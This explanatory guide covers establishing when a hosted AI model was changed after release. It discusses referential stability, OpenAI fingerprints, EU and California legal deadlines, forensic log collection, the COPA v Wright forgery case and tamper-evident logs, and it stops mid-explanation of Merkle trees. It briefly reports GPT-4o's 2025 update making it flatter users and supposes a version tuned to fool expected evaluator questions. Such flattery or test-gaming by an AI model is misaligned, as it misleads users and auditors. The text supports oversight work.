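# How to Establish When an AI Model Was Altered After Release

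## What can change after release, and why the date matters

A large language model is a computer program that generates text from its input using billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer set by training the program on data. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Few users have a copy of the model. Instead, they send text over the internet to a name such as "gpt-4o", and computers the company controls send text back. The company can replace what runs behind that name without changing the name. Auditors, regulators and courts sometimes need to know when a replacement happened, and usually only the developer has a full record.

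### What a model name leads to

The answer a user gets depends on the model's weights and on its configuration, which is everything else that shapes the answer. The configuration includes the system prompt, a text of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's words. A retrieval system may look up documents and add them to the input. Filters, which are often small models themselves, screen requests and answers for misuse. Sampling settings control how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. Routing determines which machine, and sometimes which model, handles a request. The serving software and the chips are also part of the configuration, because different chips round their arithmetic differently, and a rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen and therefore change the rest of the answer.

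Each of these parts changes on its own schedule. Training new weights takes weeks or months, while an engineer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon.

The distinction between weights and configuration is also not always clear. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's account of one group of safeguards in its 2026 model Claude Fable 5, which limit help with building advanced language models. When a request triggers them, Anthropic weakens the answer rather than sending the request to a different model. It does this by changing the prompt, by using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity to push it in a chosen direction) or by light fine-tuning (further training of a small set of weights). The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Two customers who request the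 same model name in the same minute may therefore reach different systems.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls the missing property **referential stability**. In its notation, *r*(*i*; *c*) is the system, weights and configuration together, that a model name *i* refers to on a particular occasion *c*. The name is referentially stable over a context *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same system for every *c* in *C*. The context can be a period of time, a country, a group of users or a combination of these. Stability fails when one name leads to more than one "materially different" system. The word "materially" is important because replacing a chip and replacing the weights are both changes, but only the change of weights is likely to interest a judge.

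Dating a change means finding the moment when *r*(*i*; *c*) switches from one system to another. If the company moves its customers over in groups, each group has its own such moment, and the name as a whole has no single date.

OpenAI used to return a short code with each answer, called the system fingerprint, which it described as identifying the setup that produced the answer. This was the nearest thing to a public marker of the setup. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, using the same settings and account throughout, and collected 11,600 fingerprints for each name. Four of the names included a date, which researchers and auditors widely take to mean that the model is frozen. The dated name with the fewest different fingerprints still returned 37, and the undated "gpt-4.1" returned 223. No fingerprint accounted for more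 than 18.8% of the answers under any name.

New fingerprints turn up all the time, so nobody can date a change to a model by waiting for one. A new fingerprint also does not show that OpenAI changed the weights of a dated model. The company has never published exactly what the fingerprint depends on, and a new one may reflect only new hardware or a software release. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

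### Downloadable weights, hashes and signatures

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They can later release a new version, but they cannot alter the copies other people have already downloaded. Anyone who doubts which weights a developer published at a given time can look for a copy from that time.

A hash makes the comparison easy. A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of characters, and the same file always gives the same string. Changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different string, and for the hash functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An auditor who wrote down a hash in March can therefore check in September whether the developer has handed over the same file, without having kept a copy. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, identifies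 each saved version by a hash of its contents, so the identifier always refers to that version. Git also has "branches", which are names designed to move to the newest version. The name of a hosted model behaves like a branch, but people keep citing it as if it identified one fixed version.

The hash of a weights file covers only that file, so the system prompt and the filters each need their own hash. Different hashes show that two files differ, but not necessarily that the weights do, because saving identical weights in another file format also changes the hash.

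To sign a file digitally, the developer uses a secret key to compute, from the file's hash, a value that nobody without the key could produce. Anyone can check that value against a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key vouched for that exact file. It does not show when they did so, because a developer can sign a file today and write last year's date inside it.

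Other companies often host models with downloadable weights, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that such a host may run a compressed version, a smaller imitation or a different model altogether under the original name. Surviving copies of the weights show what the developer released, but not what a particular host ran on a particular day. If the weights never left the developer, an outsider cannot use this method to establish even what was released.

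### Three dates, and a range

A new version of a model has a date on which the developer made it, one or more dates on which it went into service, and a date on which somebody recorded the change. Suppose a developer finishes training new weights on 3 March. It sends 1% of American traffic to them as a trial on 10 March, moves European customers over on 17 March, and moves everyone else on 24 March. On 2 April an employee writes "model updated, March" in the change log. The training team could honestly date the change to 3 March, a customer in Paris to 17 March, and a lawyer who reads only the log's timestamps to 2 April. Disputes often confuse these dates, and the date of the log entry is the easiest to find in the records.

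Laws define the release date differently. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is "placed on the market" under the EU's AI Act when its developer first makes it available in the Union. California's law on the most advanced models uses the term "deploying". According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, this means making a model available to a third party, unless that is primarily for development or evaluation. If the weights in the example had been an entirely new model, the 10 March trial might have counted as deployment in California before the model was placed on the EU market. The developer could argue that a 1% trial is mainly evaluation, which would make the Californian date a week or more later.

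Often nobody can prove the exact day of a change, but the evidence can narrow it to a range. For example, if a neighbour's photograph from 3 May shows a green front door and a delivery driver's photograph from 20 May shows the same door painted red, it was repainted between those dates. The first photograph sets the **earliest possible date** and the second the **latest possible date**, and each date is only as reliable as its photograph. A receipt for red paint bought on 10 May would move the earliest possible date to that day, provided the owner had no red paint already. If an entry in the owner's diary dates the painting to 6 May, it conflicts with the receipt. The entry may be a mistake or a lie, and the receipt is stronger evidence because the shop has no stake in the door.

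A range of dates is often enough. If a painter had a legal deadline of 1 May and did the work later that month, the painter missed the deadline whatever the exact day.

### Where the date decides the outcome

The AI Act's duties take effect in stages, with easier terms for products that were on the market before each stage. The EU changed part of the timetable in July 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes are in force. The current dates are as follows.

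| What was already on the market | Before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | The developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| Systems that generate audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | The developer had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output as artificial |
| High-risk systems in listed fields such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless their design changes significantly from that date on |
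| High-risk systems within products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless their design changes significantly from that date on |

For the high-risk systems, the exemption depends on when the first unit went on the market and when the design changed significantly. Under the amending text from the Council of the EU (2026), if a company lawfully put one unit of a given type and model on the market in time, later units of the same design are also exempt. A significant change to the design after the deadline ends the exemption, and the developer must then meet every requirement, including a formal assessment that the system conforms to the law. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring system would therefore keep its exemption if it were redesigned on 30 November 2027 but lose it if the same redesign came on 3 December, so a three-day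 difference in a deployment log could cost the developer a great deal of money.

General-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on, fall under a rule with nearly the opposite effect. In the European Commission's reading, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, and a model the same company later modifies is still the same model. A model that reached the market before 2 August 2025 therefore keeps its later deadline however often it is updated. The date of an update matters less here than whether the new version descends from the old pre-training run or a new one. The date of a change still matters for technical documentation, because the developer must keep it current throughout the model's life and any change makes it out of date. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever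 is higher. Its guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading.

A separate test applies when a company alters someone else's model, as it can if the weights are downloadable. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines generally presume that a change is significant, and so creates a new model, if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. The blog adds that some institutions have markedly changed a model's abilities by fine-tuning it on fairly small amounts of data.

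The deadline in the marking rule still matters after it has passed. An unmarked AI image from October 2026 breaks the rule if the system that made it came to market in September, but not if the system was already on the market in July. The date a filter was added can matter too. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the Council of the EU's text, developers of systems with other purposes must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A hash of the weights would not show whether a developer had these safeguards in December or added them in February, because that is a question about the system's configuration.

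California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced, by the law's definition) must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must give the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Showing that a report on a modified model came late requires the deployment date and some reason to call the modification substantial. The largest developers largely decide what counts as substantial, because each must describe in its published safety framework how it determines when a model is modified enough to require a report. If one of them fails to publish a required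 document, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* only the state's Attorney General can seek.

Safety tests depend on dates even where no statute does. Ristea and Mavroudis split the statement "this model is safe in respect X" into the claim that somebody tested a certain system and found it safe in that respect, and the claim that people who use the model's name now reach that same system. The second claim can become false overnight even if the first stays true, as happened to researchers who had tested GPT-4o shortly before OpenAI's April 2025 update made it flatter its users. An auditor who cannot tell whether the second claim still holds must either repeat the test on a fixed schedule or treat every use as use of an untested system, and both are burdensome. If the auditor knows that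 the change came on 17 March, tests from February remain good evidence about the older version, and a failure to reproduce them in April no longer counts against the people who ran them.

The date also matters when someone is injured. Suppose that during the rollout described above, a woman in Ohio follows a chatbot's advice on the dose of a medicine on 20 March and ends up in hospital. By then the developer has made the new weights and all of Europe is using them, but she is almost certainly on the old ones unless her account is in the 1% trial. To find out which version gave the advice, her lawyers need the routing record for her request, and the entry "model updated, March" is useless to them. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software, will bring more such questions, and the copyright litigation against OpenAI has already led to a long dispute over which logs the company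 must keep.

### The developer's stake in the answer

In nearly all of these cases, the party that holds the records has a stake in the answer. The maker of the hiring system would prefer a November date for its redesign. A developer that published its Californian report late would prefer that the deployment had also been later, or that the modification had been smaller. A company that repaired a fault after an injury may want the repair to look older than it is.

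According to Ristea and Mavroudis, an outsider can see a hosted system's outputs, any data the provider chooses to attach to them, and public documents. They stress that most changes made under an unchanged name are ordinary maintenance and involve no deceit or carelessness. They also consider a worse case, where outside testing may find nothing because the company has tuned the new version to give the old answers to the questions it expects testers to ask.

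Even an honest developer's accurate log of 2 April looks exactly like one that somebody rewrote in June and backdated. The developer knows which it has, but a court cannot tell unless something outside the developer's control preserved evidence of the entry's contents at the time.

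## Collecting the developer's records and checking them for backdating

A developer that wants to hide the date of a change would have to alter more than one log entry. Deploying new weights leaves traces in the storage system that holds them, the software that sends them to the servers, the release approval ticket and the bills for the machines. Different people administer these systems, and outside companies run some of them. If an auditor collects all the records and compares them, a false date in one will often conflict with another. Some of the most useful records expire within weeks, so the order in which the auditor requests them matters.

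### What to ask for first

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version served that customer, what prompt and sampling settings it used, how far the rollout had gone and who had approved it. In many organisations, they write, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. An outsider will not know where to look, so it helps to start by asking a release engineer to name every system that a release touches.

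The table runs from the most urgent record to the least. The lifetimes are only typical, because each company sets its own.

| Record | What it dates | Who can alter it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request logs | Which version answered a particular user at a particular moment | Engineers who administer the log store | Days to a few months |
| Deployment and rollout histories | When each version went to which servers | The deployment team | Weeks to a year |
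| Access logs | When somebody logged in to a system or changed it | System administrators | About three months to a year |
| Feature-flag changes | When a switch turned a version or filter on for a group of users | Engineers, and the vendor if an outside company hosts the switches | Months to years |
| Configuration repositories | When somebody saved a new prompt, filter rule or setting | Anyone with administrator rights | Years |
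| Stored checkpoints and their storage metadata | When a file of weights reached the store | Anyone with permission to write to the store | Until somebody deletes them to save space |
| Change tickets | When somebody requested, approved or closed a change | Ticket administrators, and often the ticket's author | Years |
| Cloud bills and the host's own records | When the developer rented machines, and how many | The cloud company | Years for bills, months for detailed records |

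Request logs come first because only they can show which version answered someone in the middle of a rollout, like the woman in Ohio who followed a chatbot's advice. If each line identifies the version that answered, the last line from the old version and the first from the new one show when each group of users was switched, often to the second. But these logs are huge and full of personal data, so companies delete them on a schedule.

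Deployment histories can disappear even faster. Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across many machines, keeps only ten old versions of a deployment by default. A team that releases every working day will lose the record of its March rollout within two weeks. The history also shows only when the new version reached the servers, and users may have received it later. Engineers often control who receives it and when with a **feature flag**, a switch that turns something on for chosen users without a new release. In the rollout described earlier, the new weights could have been on every server from 9 March, and only the flag changes would show that American trial users got them on the 10th and Europeans on the 17th.

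Access logs seldom date the change to the model, but they are useful for testing the other records. If an employee opened the change log with editing rights on 14 June, an entry dated 2 April deserves a closer look. By default, Amazon's cloud service keeps a 90-day record of administrative actions that customers cannot edit. Customers must arrange in advance to keep a longer history.

A **checkpoint** is a saved copy of the weights. On an ordinary disk, anyone with write access can set the file's modification date to any value with a single command. The large cloud storage services stamp each upload using their own clocks, so their stamps are much better evidence. A stamp of 9 March shows that those weights existed by then. It sets an earliest possible date for their deployment only if no earlier copy existed, because copying a file to a new location usually gives the copy a new stamp.

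Tickets are good evidence of who wanted a change and why, but their dates can be wrong because people often enter the planned date and forget to correct it. Cloud bills have more reliable dates, since the developer cannot rewrite the cloud company's copy, but they are less detailed. A bill might show a jump in rented chips on 9 March, for example, without identifying the weights that ran on them. Getting the cloud company's copy usually takes a separate legal demand, and there is no such copy if the developer owns its data centres.

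### Taking copies

The auditor or lawyer should start with a written preservation demand. The letter should name the models, the period and its time zone, and every system in the table, because a request for "all records about the March update" is too vague. It should cover the prompts, filters and routing as well as the weights. It should also ask the developer to switch off automatic deletion that day and to confirm in writing who did so. Cloud hosts and feature-flag vendors need their own letters. The date of the demand also shows when, at the latest, the developer knew that the records mattered, which becomes important if any go missing.

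Next, examiners copy the records. Opening a file can change its "last accessed" date, so they copy disks through a device that blocks writing, and cloud systems through a snapshot or an account with read-only rights. They should ask for each log in its original format, with its hidden fields, because a screenshot or spreadsheet leaves out most of what the later checks depend on. It also helps to have someone from the auditor's side run or watch the export, because whoever writes the query decides which records are left out.

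The auditor then computes a hash of every file on the spot and gives both sides the list of hashes the same day, so anyone can later check that the copy in court matches the one the auditor took. This check cannot detect changes made before the hash was computed, so a log forged in May will still match a hash taken in June. Each copy has a custody record that lists the machine it came from, the person who took it, the time, the hash and everyone who has held it since. If a copy stops matching its hash, the auditor can use the record to narrow down where the copy changed.

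### Correcting a clock

Every date in a log comes from a machine's clock, so the auditor should compare each clock with a reliable reference during collection and record the difference. Suppose that on 20 June the deployment server's clock reads 12:07:00 when the reference reads 12:00:00, so the server is seven minutes fast. Its log has the new weights going live in Europe at 00:04:10 Universal Time on 17 March. Subtracting seven minutes moves the release to 23:57:10 on 16 March.

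That correction assumes the clock was already seven minutes fast in March. Perhaps an engineer set it correctly on 1 January and it has gained time steadily since. By 20 June it has then been running for 170 days, of which 75 had passed by 17 March:

error on 17 March = 7 minutes × 75 ÷ 170 ≈ 3 minutes 5 seconds

The weights would then have gone live at 00:01:05 on 17 March. To decide between the two answers, the auditor needs an event that both this server and a machine with a reliable clock recorded that night. If the flag vendor's system sent a message at 00:06:55 and the server logged its arrival at 00:10:00, the server was about 3 minutes 5 seconds fast, and the change happened on the 17th. Without such an event, and assuming only that the server was between zero and seven minutes fast, the auditor should report the whole range from 23:57:10 on 16 March to 00:04:10 on 17 March.

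Most servers continually correct their clocks over the network and are wrong by only a small fraction of a second. Time zones cause more mistakes, because many logs leave out the zone. Four minutes past midnight on 17 March in Universal Time is still the afternoon of 16 March in San Francisco.

### Signs of backdating in ordinary logs

Databases usually number their entries as they arrive. Suppose the entry "model updated, March" has the number 9,310 and the date 2 April, while entries 9,309 and 9,311 both date from the middle of June. Somebody almost certainly wrote entry 9,310 in June. An employee catching up on paperwork might honestly have entered the date of the event, but the entry is still not a record made in April. A missing number is weaker evidence. Somebody may have deleted an entry, but many databases also skip a number when an operation fails halfway. The auditor should compare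 the gaps around the disputed date with those in a few ordinary months.

After correcting for clock errors, the auditor puts the entries from every system on one timeline and looks for events in an impossible order. For example, a developer cannot have deployed weights on 24 February if the training run that produced them ended on 3 March, or approved a release in March based on a test that first ran in May.

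Software versions can also reveal forgeries. If the developer's logging program first included a "region" field in its May release, an entry dated 2 April that has this field came from that release or a later one. This can happen innocently when a company moves its old logs to a new system and converts them all to the new format, sometimes with new dates as well. But a migration affects all the old entries alike, so a single April entry in the May format among hundreds in the old format is much harder to explain.

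The most useful check is to compare the developer's records with records kept on systems it does not run, such as the feature-flag vendor's history, the cloud bill, an email on a customer's server or answers that users saved. The developer would need somebody else's help to make those records match a false date.

If these checks turn up a conflict, that is good evidence that something is wrong, but finding no conflicts may just mean that a forger was careful. The checks also can't find a change that nobody recorded.

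### Why Git dates prove little

Developers often keep system prompts, filter rules and deployment settings in Git, but the dates in a Git history are easy to fake. Each saved version, or commit, has one date for when the author wrote the change and another for when somebody added it to the history. Git takes both dates from the clock on the user's machine, and the user can override either with a simple setting, so an engineer could create three years of convincing history in an afternoon.

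Git dates can mislead even when nobody has falsified them. When engineers rewrite their commit history to tidy it up, Git commonly keeps the original author date but records a new committer date. A prompt with an author date of 3 March may therefore have joined the main branch on 17 March and reached users even later.

Git's commit hashes can reveal backdating only if someone has a record of the old hashes from outside the rewritten repository. Each hash is computed from the commit's contents, its dates and the hash of the commit before it, so backdating an old commit changes its hash and every later one. The rewritten repository is still internally consistent, but its hashes will differ from the old ones if a contractor has a copy from April, or if a build server recorded the hash of the version it built on 16 March. The auditor should therefore ask for these, and for the hosting service's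 record of when each commit arrived, which uses the service's clock rather than the engineer's. Git also keeps a log of recent branch changes, called the reflog, on each engineer's machine. By default its entries expire after 90 days, or after 30 for commits that are no longer in the current history, which include those replaced in a rewrite.

### *COPA v Wright*

An English case shows what these methods can do with enough time and money. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown person who launched Bitcoin with a paper in October 2008. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, asked the High Court in London to declare that he was not. Wright produced drafts, emails and accounts with dates that supported his story. In *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Craig Steven Wright* (2024), Mr Justice Mellor ruled against him and found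 that he had forged documents "on a grand scale". The *COPA v Wright Identity Issue Judgment Appendix* (2024) covers COPA's forgery allegations in 150 pages, and the judge found every one proved.

COPA's forensic expert, Mr Madden, wrote a first report of about 970 pages, including appendices, which Wright received on 1 September 2023 (judgment, *Service of Madden1, and further applications*). Five more reports followed. Wright soon announced that he had found an old drive containing a disk image, a complete copy of a computer's disk, which he said he had made on 31 October 2007 and had not edited since.

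The image did begin as a genuine copy of a 2007 computer, but somebody had added files to it between 17 and 19 September 2023 with the clock set back to 31 October 2007. The clock trick gave the new files the right visible dates. It did not deal with the following traces:

- The 2007 computer ran Windows XP, which does not write a certain kind of transaction log. The image contained such logs, and they recorded edits on 17 September 2023.
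- Windows labels each file with an identifier for the user who made it. More than 165,000 files, over 99% of the user documents, had the identifier of the original computer's user. Seventy-one of Wright's new documents had a different one, including all those that supported his claim.
- Other identifiers, which Windows creates during some file operations, placed the editing in sessions on 17, 18 and 19 September.
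- Madden recovered two deleted versions of the image that matched the final one except for about 0.5% of the data. That remainder held the new documents and their earlier drafts. In one draft, the words "the original Bitcoin White Paper" stood where the final version had "the proposed Timecoin system".

Wright's own expert on the disk image agreed that it was not authentic and that a user had edited it on those September days.

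Wright's other documents showed more ordinary signs of backdating. One set of notes, supposedly from autumn 2008, contained equations from a program released in February 2013 and a hidden web address that did not exist before April 2019. Another file recorded more than 57 days of editing, although its creation and last-save dates were less than two days apart. Madden took this as a sign that somebody had changed the computer's clock. In a PDF of the Bitcoin paper, the dates shown by an ordinary PDF viewer were from early 2008, but a second creation date deeper in the file was still 24 March 2009, as in the genuine published version.

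The accounting records are the closest parallel to a developer's change log. Madden exposed backdated entries by listing them in the order the database had received them. Wright replied that software updates had relabelled his old entries with recent version numbers. The judge answered that updates would have given every entry the same version number, but the entries had different ones.

Much of the evidence that discredited Wright came from records he did not control. He had relied on screenshots of card payments from 2008. The screenshots were taken with software from 2018, but his bank kept records online for no more than two years. After Madden's first report, Wright turned to plain-text files for the typesetting program LaTeX, which contain almost no hidden dates. He kept them on Overleaf, a website for editing such files, which stored every edit. Its history showed that he created the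 main file, blank, on 19 November 2023 and edited it at least 211 times by 1 December. His opponents turned this history into an animation and played it in court.

The High Court called Madden's evidence compelling and noted that Wright's own experts often supported it, while no expert supported Wright's explanations. Wright blamed hackers, former lawyers and an anonymous Reddit user, among others. COPA pointed out that he had refused to let anyone inspect the devices the documents came from, and that new documents helpful to his case kept appearing after each setback. Mellor found "without hesitation" that Wright was responsible for all the forgeries. He considered each document separately but also treated the allegations as supporting one another, so a weak excuse for one document became less credible when considered alongside dozens of others.

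Wright mostly forged office documents and disk images, which are full of hidden dates, but an AI developer's server logs may be plain text. The developer's engineers also control the clocks, user accounts and old software versions on their own machines. The High Court described most of Wright's forgeries as "clumsy", and a competent team could avoid the mistakes that Madden found on the disk. It would have much more trouble with records held by outsiders, the equivalents of Overleaf and the bank. A company would also need several employees to keep quiet, whereas Wright mainly had to keep his own story consistent.

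### What the law requires developers to keep

Good records are much easier to demand if the law already required the developer to keep them. The EU's AI Act has four relevant articles, but they cover only high-risk systems and do not apply yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the July 2026 amendments postponed them to the two high-risk dates given earlier, December 2027 and August 2028. A general-purpose chatbot falls under these articles only if it forms part of a high-risk system.

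Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider is usually the developer. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as an employer with a hiring tool.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
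| 18 | Developer | Keep the technical and quality-management documentation for 10 years after the system comes to market |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs for at least six months |

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and any "substantial modification". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a record of the changes that concern an auditor. But the article lists those events only for one group of biometric systems. It does not require a version identifier on each log line or prohibit editing a log afterwards.

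Article 18, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a ten-year retention period for documents such as the technical file and the declaration of conformity. Under Article 19 on the same site, the developer must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Suppose a hiring system rejects an applicant in January 2028 and she sues in September. The documentation will still exist, but the log of which version assessed her may be gone, perhaps lawfully. She could argue that six months was too short for a hiring system, but a deleted log would still be unavailable.

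Article 26 may help her. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, gives the same six-month minimum for deployers. If the employer holds its own copy of the logs, anyone backdating a change has to alter both copies. An auditor should ask the two companies separately and compare their answers.

An older American rule, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is stricter about editing. It dates from 1997 and covers electronic records that companies must keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, for example in drug manufacturing. It requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the time of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide what was there before, and the trail must be kept at least as long as the record it describes. Most AI developers are not subject to the rule, and the FDA announced in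 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement. But the rule addresses the problem that Article 12 leaves open, because the trail would show if an entry dated April was added in June.

A technical standard on logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, may fill in some of the detail. It sets out common capabilities, requirements and a shared model for the information in a log. In June 2026 ISO, the international standards body, listed it as in the final steps of production. The German standards body DIN lists a European version at the final-draft stage. iTeh's catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives a planned publication date of 14 June 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties begin.

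Ojewale and colleagues make a more specific proposal than the Act, in which a developer's systems would send an event to one shared trail whenever a deployment finishes, a rollout widens or a serving setting changes. The people who approve releases would record their decisions there too. They have written a small open-source library to show that this takes little extra code. The trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another, and it contains only records from sources that somebody has connected to it. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so editing or removing an old one breaks the chain of hashes.

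## Logs that reveal tampering

A chain of hashes like the one in Ojewale and colleagues' library exposes some kinds of cheating and has no effect on others. Suppose the developer keeps a log of its March rollout, with one entry for each step. It could then:

- edit an entry, for example by moving the European switch from 17 March to 14 March
- delete the entry for the American trial
- write an entry in June and date it 2 April
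- cut off everything after 20 March and blame a crash
- give a customer a log in which Europe switched on 17 March, and a regulator one in which it switched on 24 March
- turn off a filter and never record it.

Crashes and carelessness can have some of the same effects as tampering, since crashes destroy the ends of logs and engineers forget to write things down. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent any of this. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider it impractical to stop a dishonest log keeper from altering or destroying records in its own custody. They aim instead for a log in which other people can detect such tampering.

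### Hash chains

A hash chain links its entries as Git links its commits, by making each hash cover the one before it. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives the usual rule, which in slightly simpler symbols is:

*h*₀ = 0 and *h*ⱼ = H(*h*ⱼ₋₁ ‖ *e*ⱼ)

Here *e*ⱼ is the text of entry *j*, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a block of zeros because the first entry has no predecessor. The table shows a log of three entries before and after somebody edits the second. The four-character hashes are illustrations. SHA-256, a very common hash function, produces 64 characters.

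| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 March: new weights to 1% of American traffic | 7a1c | 7a1c |
| 2 | 17 March (edited to 14 March): new weights to Europe | e03f | 91d4 |
| 3 | 24 March: new weights to everyone else | 52b9 | c6e8 |

If the forger changes the date but leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 91d4 for the second entry, where the log has e03f. Replacing e03f with 91d4 only moves the mismatch to the third entry, whose hash depended on e03f. Deleting, swapping or inserting entries breaks the chain in the same way.

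But the forger can also replace 52b9 with c6e8. The log then has a false date and a valid chain.

### A valid chain can still be a forgery

A valid chain does not prove that nobody has altered a log, although developers of logging software often present it as proof. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a free logging library for AI-assisted work such as auditing. Nakrani edited, deleted, reordered or inserted events in 2,000 randomized trials, and the library's check caught every change, but nobody repaired the rest of the chain in those trials. Nakrani accepts that whoever controls the storage could recompute all of it. The library needed about 39 microseconds to record each event in a log of 100,000, so a developer could rebuild the entire log around a false date in roughly four seconds, and the rebuilt log would pass the check.

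But the rebuilt log, like a rewritten Git history, has a different final hash. Suppose the developer emailed the original hash, 52b9, to a customer on 1 April. The email is an anchor, and the developer must then produce a log that ends in 52b9. Kao proves that the developer cannot do this with a different history, as long as the hash function is sound. The proof works backwards from the final hash. If two different logs of the same length both end in that hash, then at some step two different inputs must have produced the same output, and a good hash function makes such a pair infeasible to find.

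Kao calls this property "non-equivocation", a stronger name than the proof supports. The proof rules out two histories with the same final hash, but a developer could still keep two histories with different final hashes and show each to a different person.

Any change the developer makes to the three entries after the email of 1 April can be detected. The email does not show that the first entry was written on 10 March, because the developer could have made up all three on 31 March. The developer could also change a fourth entry undetected until the next anchor. So a valid chain proves only that the entries covered by the first anchor an outsider kept have not changed since that anchor.

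An anchor therefore shows the latest date an entry could have been written, but not the earliest. The hash emailed on 1 April doesn't cover the fourth entry, but the developer might have written that entry in March and sent the customer an out-of-date hash. An email retrieved from a customer's server is decent evidence of when the anchor arrived, and specialised timestamp services provide better evidence.

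### Keys that protect older entries from an intruder

A hacker or a single employee may gain control of the logging computer in June and want to change what it recorded in March. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) works out the mathematics of a defence for this case. The computer replaces its secret key at regular intervals, so that a thief who steals the current key cannot work out the earlier ones.

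Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, build a complete log on this idea. The logging computer begins with a secret key *A*₀, and a trusted computer elsewhere has a copy. For each entry, the logging computer extends a hash chain and then uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the latest hash. Nobody can produce the right code without the key. It then derives the next key by hashing the current one and erases the current one for good:

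*A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ)

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Changing entry 300 would require key 300, and getting that from key 501 would require reversing the hash function. The intruder can still delete entries, but the trusted computer can derive every key from *A*₀ and will detect missing or wrong codes. Cutting off the end of the log is also detectable, because a properly closed log finishes with a special closing entry and the intruder has no key for adding one at an earlier position.

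Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder controls whatever the computer logs after the break-in. Cryptography also cannot stop the intruder from deleting entries. Preventing that would take something like a paper printout or a disc that nobody can overwrite. They also note that if the logging computer has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one, it can simply send each entry there immediately. Most servers in a data centre have such a connection, so this simpler method will often be enough for an AI developer.

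The scheme also depends on the logging computer erasing its old keys. A developer that plans to cheat from the start can keep a copy of *A*₀, derive every later key and write any history it likes with correct codes. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that the log keeper is untrustworthy from the first day, which is sensible in a dispute with the developer. Changing keys are more useful when the developer blames an intruder for a suspicious entry, because they show which entries an intruder could have altered.

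One extension in Schneier and Kelsey's paper does help against a dishonest company. Two computers regularly exchange the latest hashes from their logs, and each records the other's hash in its own log. If the developer's deployment server did this with a computer at the feature-flag vendor, the developer could not rewrite its March entries without creating a mismatch with the hashes in the vendor's log.

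### Merkle trees

Checking a chain means going through it link by link, which is slow for a log of every request to a popular model. Crosby and Wallach give the example of a log with 80 million events. Proving that one randomly chosen event belongs to it might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain. Their own system did it with 3 KB, using a **Merkle tree**. It hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. A tree for seven entries has this shape:

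```
                  root
               /        \
           1–4            5–7
          /   \          /   \
       1–2     3–4    5–6     7
       / \     / \    / \
      1   2   3   4  5   6
```

The label "3–4" stands for the hash of the two hashes below it, and the labels above it work the same way. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, puts a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that a forger can't pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

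Suppose the developer wants to show a court entry 4 and keep the other six private. The court's expert already has the root, from an anchor. The developer hands over entry 4 and three hashes, those labelled 3, 1–2 and 5–7. The expert then takes these steps:

1. Hash entry 4.
2. Combine the result with hash 3, which gives 3–4.
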